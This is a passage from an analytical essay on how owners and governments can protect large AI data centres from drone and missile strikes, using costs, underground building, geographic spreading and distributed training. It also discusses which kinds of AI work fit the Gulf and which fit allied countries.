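| Shahed-type attack drone | $20,000–$50,000 |
| Small interceptor drone of the kind Ukraine uses | $2,000–$5,000 |
| One missile for the American Patriot air defence system | $4 million |
| One rack's share of the equipment at the imagined 1 GW site | $5.8 million |

Suppose an enemy sends 100 drones at $50,000 each, for $5 million in total. Firing two Patriot missiles at each drone would cost $800 million. Sending three $5,000 interceptor drones after each one would cost $1.5 million.

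The defender should compare the price of a missile with the damage it prevents, and a Patriot missile costs less than one rack of AI equipment. The first comparison therefore doesn't show that air defence is uneconomic, though people often cite it for that purpose. Supply is a tighter limit than price. The manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025, so this one attack would use up a third of a year's production. Interceptor drones are much easier to replace, but they can't stop cruise or ballistic missiles, and Iran says it used cruise missiles against the AWS site in Bahrain.

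No defence stops everything. If 95 of the 100 drones failed to get through and each of the other five destroyed 1% of the site, the owner would still lose $2.5 billion.

### Building underground

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, makes the strongest argument against burying AI clusters. According to the paper, an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively hard. Rivals could also sabotage the project during the long construction, and burial would not protect against hackers or disloyal staff.

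The paper does not break down these costs where it makes the claim, and its theory depends on data centres staying vulnerable. The independent estimates are lower, but they cover much smaller sites. After Ukraine's attacks in October 2026, Russia's digital ministry recommended building the most important new data centres underground or in bunkers, prompting several Russian experts to estimate the cost.

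The consultancy iKS-Consulting put the extra cost of an underground data centre at 30–40%, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground due to attacks*. Industry sources told Kommersant FM that it was probably about 40%, mainly in running costs. Ilya Massukh, who heads a Russian centre for replacing imported technology, told the news service NSN that an underground site would cost about twice as much as a well-equipped surface one, or slightly less than that in an abandoned mine.

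| Estimate | Kind of site | Cost | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| iKS-Consulting | Russian data centres, with 5–10 MW sites expected | 30–40% more | Not given |
| Sources of Kommersant FM | Russian data centres | About 40% more | Not given |
| Massukh | Protected Russian data centres | About twice as much | 2–3 years |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The world's largest AI cluster, safe from missiles | Several hundred billion dollars in total | 3–5 times as long |

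If burying the imagined 1 GW site added 30% to 100% to its $10.7 billion construction cost, the extra $3.2 billion to $10.7 billion would be 6–21% of the site's total cost, which is expensive but not ruinous. A four-year delay could cost more, around $22 billion at the $5.5 billion a year implied by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that burial is a bad choice for a company in a race, even if they overstate the cost of digging.

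These figures are all uncertain, because nobody is publicly known to have built an underground AI cluster of this size. Pionen, a data centre 30 metres down in a former nuclear shelter in Stockholm, has a capacity of a little over 1 MW. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) calls such bunkers a specialised niche and an expensive solution.

Heat is the hardest engineering problem in burying a data centre. Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat, so a buried 1 GW site would have to move roughly a gigawatt of heat to the surface. Anton Averyanov of the Russian IT group ST IT told Kommersant FM that although the soil is cool, a buried data centre turns into something like a bathhouse. The chillers would probably stay above ground, along with the power lines and many of the transformers, and an attacker could still shut the site down by hitting them. But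 the chips, which make up most of the site's value, would survive, so the owner would face a long outage rather than the loss of the whole site.

### What the UAE is considering

The UAE may combine several of these measures. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, based on six unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that officials were likely to replace the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with data centres spread across the country. The 1 GW first phase would stay in place, with some extra protection against air attack.

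Officials were considering putting some data centres underground and building those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. It probably includes blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling as well. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final, or how it would affect the cost and timetable. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

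Moving military data to separate sites could also weaken an attacker's legal argument for striking the commercial ones. But the mountains are in the northern and eastern emirates, parts of which are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. The first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. Being near the base may give the site better air defence, but may also expose it to more missiles.

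### Keeping copies abroad

Oleksandr Olshansky, the president of MiroHost, doubts that physical protection can work in a war zone. He told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system could cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. Reserve capacity abroad kept most of his customers online after the attack on his Kyiv site, but the company had roughly doubled its computing capacity to create that reserve.

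Building a backup for a $50 billion cluster would be prohibitively expensive, but an owner with several sites needs less spare capacity. If five equal sites each run at 80% of capacity, the other four can take over the work of any one that fails. The owner pays for a quarter more capacity than it normally uses. If a site fails, it can also pause its own research to free chips for paying customers.

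Copying data is much cheaper than duplicating computing, but many cloud customers don't do it. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers already let customers spread their work across regions, but that many don't because it is expensive and complicated.

In February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament lifted a ban on public bodies keeping data in the cloud. ORF Middle East, a research group, says this allowed companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to move government data out before Russian forces targeted the data centres. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices and said that year that it had helped to save more than 10 petabytes of Ukrainian data. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about three months.

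ORF Middle East warns that Gulf rules requiring some data to stay in the country could prevent a similar rescue, and suggests that governments approve emergency transfers in advance. An owner should ask for that approval before it builds, because a government in a crisis may not want its data to leave. In November 2026 President Putin authorised temporary use of foreign data centres, but Vedomosti reported that Russia's digital minister said later that month that the state would rather see data centres go underground than abroad.

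Operators can also move small AI clusters. UA.News reports that Yandex moved all three of its supercomputers after the October strikes, and that the company says the attacks did not damage them. If that is true, Russia lost less AI computing than first reports suggested. But the three machines have fewer than 4,000 Nvidia chips between them, less than 1% of the number at the imagined 1 GW site.

### Can training be spread across several sites?

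Stein (2026) argues in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* that cheap drones have turned the concentration of infrastructure from a cost advantage into a security risk. AI training is an extreme case because it works best with all the chips close together.

In ordinary training, the chips have to exchange results after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, a link between two sites has to carry at least 1.6 terabits a second to avoid delaying training. Networks inside a data centre routinely carry this much, but carrying it between cities takes a lot of dedicated fibre.

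Large companies can afford the fibre to link distant sites. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected AI campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometres apart, so that they could work on the same training job. Epoch AI estimated the same year that a 10 GW training run across about two dozen sites was technically feasible. Both examples are in the United States, where a company can lay its own cables without crossing a war zone or a narrow strait.

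The alternative is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the link in the example would need about 3.2 gigabits a second. In January 2025, Google researchers reported that an improved version needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and gave similar results for models with up to 4 billion weights.

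In 2026, Google DeepMind used a further version, Decoupled DiLoCo, to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In tests, training continued even after the system lost entire groups of chips. That is close to what an owner in a war zone would want, but the model had about 1% as many weights as the trillion-weight example. Small losses in quality might matter more to a company competing to build the best model.

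Some kinds of training are easier to spread across several sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Separate sites can generate the attempts as long as they regularly receive the model's updated weights. In May 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect released a 32-billion-weight model that it had trained this way on computers contributed by people around the world.

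If one of four equal sites is destroyed, a training run with 90 days left would take about 120 days on the other three. That delay of about 30 days is far shorter than the years it would take to replace a single large cluster. But each DiLoCo site holds a full copy of the weights, so spreading training across sites gives thieves and host governments more places to steal them from.

Splitting capacity across several sites also protects it better if the sites are far apart. Four sites in the UAE would all be within Iran's range and might share a power grid and a limited stock of interceptors. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* cites an estimate that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones. An owner would get more protection by pairing a Gulf site with one on another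 continent. Training methods like DiLoCo might make this practical over ordinary undersea cables.

### Who should pay, and who gives the orders?

The owner should pay for screens, spares and backups, because it benefits directly and chooses the design. If the state paid, the owner would have less reason to avoid putting everything in one place. Air defence also protects the surrounding area, and normally only a government can operate it, so the host could pay for it as part of attracting the investment, or charge the owner a fee. The home state has good reason to contribute if it regards the cluster as a strategic asset, or if its own war has made the site a target.

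The host's armed forces would have to command the defence, because they control the airspace and a mistaken shot could bring down an airliner or drop debris on a town. American forces based nearby might help, but they would follow their own government's orders. An owner can't expect either force to put the data centre first. When interceptors are scarce, a Gulf government will probably protect the desalination plants that supply its drinking water before a foreign company's data centre.

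ORF Middle East recommends including data centres in national defence planning. An owner could ask the host country to agree in advance who will warn the staff, who may switch on a jammer and what priority the site will have. The owner should also ask where the air defence battery will be, because the battery is a lawful military target and missiles aimed at it may hit the data centre.

Russia already has a version of this arrangement. The digital ministry recommends that operators of all data centres, whoever owns them, work with the defence ministry and the National Guard, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to move its data centers underground due to Ukrainian attacks*. It also proposed a coordination centre to connect operators with the military and emergency services, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*. Operators have begun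 installing nets, and their customers may pay up to 10% more.

A decree from late August 2026 lets the Russian state temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. A foreign owner should check the host country's law for similar powers before signing. If the law forbids the owner to shoot down drones but lets the government take over a poorly defended site, the threat of an enemy attack could give the host legal grounds to seize the cluster.

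## Which AI work should be placed in which countries?

An owner that can't rely on the host country's air defences can put the work somewhere safer. What it gives up depends on what the cluster is for and how soon the owner could build elsewhere.

### The main positions

Aschenbrenner wants the most advanced AI work to stay in democracies because he fears that host governments elsewhere would seize clusters and steal weights. Brookings' warning about physical safety supports his view. But a developer that waits years for electricity from the American grid also loses ground to its rivals.

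Phillips-Robins and two Carnegie colleagues would spread data centre construction across a loose network of democracies. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has cool weather and wind, and Australia has sun. Losing one site would matter less, and voters might object less if their country didn't carry the whole burden. The researchers would still work with the Gulf states, but warn against depending on them because of their ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance and the danger of war. The title of a Foreign Affairs essay, *Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf*, states the objection more bluntly.

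Others would build abroad through partnerships that come with security safeguards, as Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025. Washington can later drop the conditions it sets, however, and the July 2026 rule removed those attached to G42's licence.

The Trump administration treats the risk in the Gulf as manageable, as did Amos Hochstein, an energy envoy under President Biden. Hochstein said in October 2025 that he would "rather work with the UAE than with Spain", according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). He complained that Spain had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its intelligence systems, and argued that countries Washington turned away could move closer to China.

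DGA Group saw no significant capital flight from the Gulf in the second week of the war with Iran, though it expected the conflict to test investment for the rest of the year. A Middle East Institute analysis suggests the war could even strengthen the case for building in the Gulf, because Asia's advanced economies depend on its oil and gas. Both are evidence about the region's economy and are of little use for estimating the chance of a drone hitting a particular building.

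These positions are closer than they seem. Aschenbrenner would share AI products with the Gulf, and the Carnegie researchers would build some sites there. Both disagree with the administration mainly about how much computing power to put in the region and which models to run on it.

### What is a Gulf site worth?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW site in each of ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. Such a site is large but too small to train a frontier model. They estimated the costs of construction, chips, electricity and tax, and the revenue over 12 years. They assumed that the owner would rent out each Nvidia GB200 chip for $10 an hour initially, keep the chips busy 70% of the time and replace them every four years.

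Speed had the largest estimated effect on a data centre's value. A typical project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. For an American site worth $10 billion, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million.

The UAE came first, with a site worth 3.5% more than an American one. That is about $350 million, almost exactly what Phillips-Robins and colleagues say a six-month delay would cost. The difference in building times is also well within the margin of error. The American figure is an average of 18 months for sites that start on their own gas turbines and 30 months for those that wait for the grid, and the researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in their figures for other countries.

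GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared sites of the same size in the two countries and found similar total costs. Its estimates were provisional, because nobody had yet built a 100 MW data centre in the UAE, and they left out differences in the wait for a grid connection. So the UAE's advantage may come largely from building faster, and a war would interrupt that building.

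The Carnegie researchers tested two war scenarios.

| Scenario | Delay in the UAE | Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | War insurance per year | Value compared with an American site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% lower |

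The insurance assumptions are low compared with the 5% that insurers were charging in April 2026. At that rate, premiums on a site costing $4.4 billion would be $220 million a year. Over 12 years, discounted at the model's rate of 6%, they would total about $1.8 billion, or 18% of the site's value. Prices probably won't stay that high for 12 years, but the result depends heavily on this input.

The model also assumes that customers pay the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. By the same ratio, the UAE's advantage would disappear if customers paid 2% less for computing there because they feared another outage.

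### How much risk would cancel the advantage?

The war scenarios don't include an uninsured loss of the site. To add one, let *h* be the extra chance each year of losing a site in the UAE completely, compared with one in the United States. Suppose the site's value falls evenly to zero over 12 years, and that any loss comes at the start of a year. The owner would then lose all of the value in the first year, eleven-twelfths in the second, and so on:

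> expected loss = h × (12/12 + 11/12 + … + 1/12) = 6.5h

The 3.5% advantage disappears when 6.5h equals 3.5%, which makes *h* about 0.54% a year.

The Carnegie model instead defines value as the cash flow over 12 years, minus the cost of the site and its replacement chips, plus a terminal value, which estimates what the business would still be worth at the end. The terminal value is eight times the business's average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Both parts are discounted at 6% a year after inflation. Because the model treats the site as still worth something after 12 years, the owner has more to lose in the later years.

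The model also understates what a missile would destroy, because it subtracts construction costs. An owner that loses a finished site loses the site's future profit and any spending on it that has not yet been earned back. The third row below adds that unrecovered spending, using Epoch AI's costs of $3 billion for equipment, written off over four years, and $1.4 billion for everything else, written off over 12 years.

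| Assumption | Expected loss | Break-even risk per year | Equivalent to one loss every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value falls evenly to zero over 12 years | 6.5h | 0.54% | 186 years |
| Steady cash flow, with the terminal value and 6% discount rate | 7.8h | 0.45% | 223 years |
| Value falls evenly, plus money not yet earned back | 9.7h | 0.36% | 276 years |
| Value falls evenly, but each attack destroys only a fifth of what is left | 1.3h | 2.7% | 37 years |

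If a war like the one in 2026 comes once in 30 years and a given site has a one-in-five chance of being destroyed in it, the yearly risk of destruction is 0.67%. That would be enough to cancel the advantage under any of the first three assumptions. An owner could accept more risk if it expected attacks to do only limited damage, as in the last row.

The owner's alternative matters just as much. If building in the United States meant waiting an extra year, the UAE's advantage would rise to about 9%, and the break-even risk under the first assumption would rise to 1.4%. But the calculation covers only the owner's money, not the harm to the home state if someone steals the weights, so a company might reasonably choose a site that its government would reject.

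### Could the United States and its allies build enough?

Electricity is the main limit on building data centres in the United States. Projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for a grid connection, according to Zanon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new power sources connected in 2023 had waited five years on average, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Gas turbines let a data centre start before it has a grid connection, but the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. CSIS describes the Gulf states as increasingly indispensable to AI's expansion for this reason.

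Political opposition is also increasingly limiting data centre construction. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which have been friendly to data centres, have proposed bills to block new ones. Days after the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

These limits slow construction but haven't stopped it. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus in southern Ohio for 20 years. That is twice the planned size of the UAE campus, although much remains to be done before a leased site is working. More flexible use of the grid would also help. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union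 could fit in about 110 GW of new data centres if those sites could cut their demand 1% of the time.

Allied countries offer safer sites but often slower ones. An 18-month delay, about the difference between Germany and the United States, would cost a 100 MW American site $877 million, or nearly 9% of its value. Finland and Canada, however, rank just behind the United States. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Allied countries also carry some political risk, as the Dutch intervention at Nexperia showed.

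The Gulf could not replace all these places. Its countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. Running 10 GW of AI computing all year would use about 11% of the Gulf's total.

### What host governments want

The UAE wants income that doesn't depend on oil, and a say in how others use AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government with data centres in its territory can tax them, inspect them and require their owners to work with local firms. Such a government also has less reason to fear that a foreign supplier will cut off its access to AI in a crisis, although it still needs the supplier's chips and updates.

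The UAE is spending heavily to attract this work. Zanon reports that state companies have arranged financing for a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and for a $980 million gas plant intended for data centres. These plants shift the obsolescing bargain slightly in the data centre owner's favour, because the host now also has money tied up in things it can't move. It could sell the electricity to other users, but perhaps not all of it at once.

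Abu Dhabi's government is also becoming a customer. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot that uses OpenAI's models to check applications against official rules, starting with food imports. The models run on chips inside the UAE. If more public services come to depend on such a system, the government would disrupt its own work by shutting down the data centre running it.

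The host runs risks as well. According to Hindustan Times, Iran had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE by September 2026, far more than it fired at Israel. An American cluster gives Iran another target. The UAE has let some organisations move data abroad while Amazon repairs its sites, despite its usually strict rules on keeping data in the country. The UAE's interests are therefore closer to those of a cautious owner than they were before the war.

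### Where the Gulf projects stand

Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, is still going ahead. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion. In October 2025, Semafor reported that the first 200 MW were on schedule to open in 2026. A year later, Zanon found it unclear how far the work had progressed.

OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had still not signed a lease in September 2026, and the deal appeared to have stalled, though the company told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. On 2 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, covering government services, investment analysis, energy and the supply of AI to local businesses and schools. No Stargate lease is publicly known to have followed. OpenAI may be waiting for the revised design or bargaining over terms, but so far it has committed more clearly to selling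 AI in the UAE than to occupying the cluster.

Reuters reported that the UAE would probably spread the other 4 GW around the country. That layout would suit inference better than training. Zanon notes that each extra site would also need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

Saudi Arabia's projects are smaller and at an earlier stage. According to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, Nebius has a preliminary deal for 50 MW, half of the first 100 MW at a planned 360 MW campus in Neom, a new development on the Red Sea. Humain separately plans 84 MW of computing with Nvidia, using about 27,000 chips, roughly 5% of the number at the imagined 1 GW site. Neom is much further from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, but the Houthis have fired missiles at Israel, which is further from Yemen than Neom is.

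Almost three months after the March strikes, The Next Web reported that developers had paused or were taking longer over some decisions. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues found in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the richest Gulf states were pressing on. Both can be true, because the states are spending partly for influence and can wait longer than other investors for a return.

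### Matching the work to the place

Different kinds of AI work can tolerate different losses.

| Work | If the site stops for months | If someone copies what is on it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A long delay, unless another very large cluster is free | A rival gets a model that may not even be public yet | The home state, or close allies with strong security |
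| Research experiments | Some delay, but many small jobs can move | A rival learns the developer's methods | The home state or close allies, at several sites |
| Answering the public's requests | Little harm if other sites have spare capacity | A rival gets the model, though the owner can choose which one to expose | Many countries, including the Gulf |
| The host government's data and services | Public services fail unless there is a copy abroad | An enemy gets state secrets | The host country, with a backup in a friendly one |
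| The home government's classified work | Military or intelligence work may stop | An enemy gets state secrets | The home state or its own bases |

Putting public inference in the Gulf is reasonable if the owner keeps its newest models elsewhere. The owner would give up some sales, because customers there would get an older model or a slightly slower connection to a newer one.

A rule limiting which weights may enter the site would protect the owner better than a ban on training. As Aschenbrenner warned, some training looks much like inference, and using spare capacity in Abu Dhabi for reinforcement learning would require the owner to send the newest weights there.

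The owner should also limit how much of its capacity it puts in one exposed region. If its sites normally run at 80% of capacity, the limit is about a fifth of the total, because the remaining sites couldn't serve everyone if a region with a larger share were lost.
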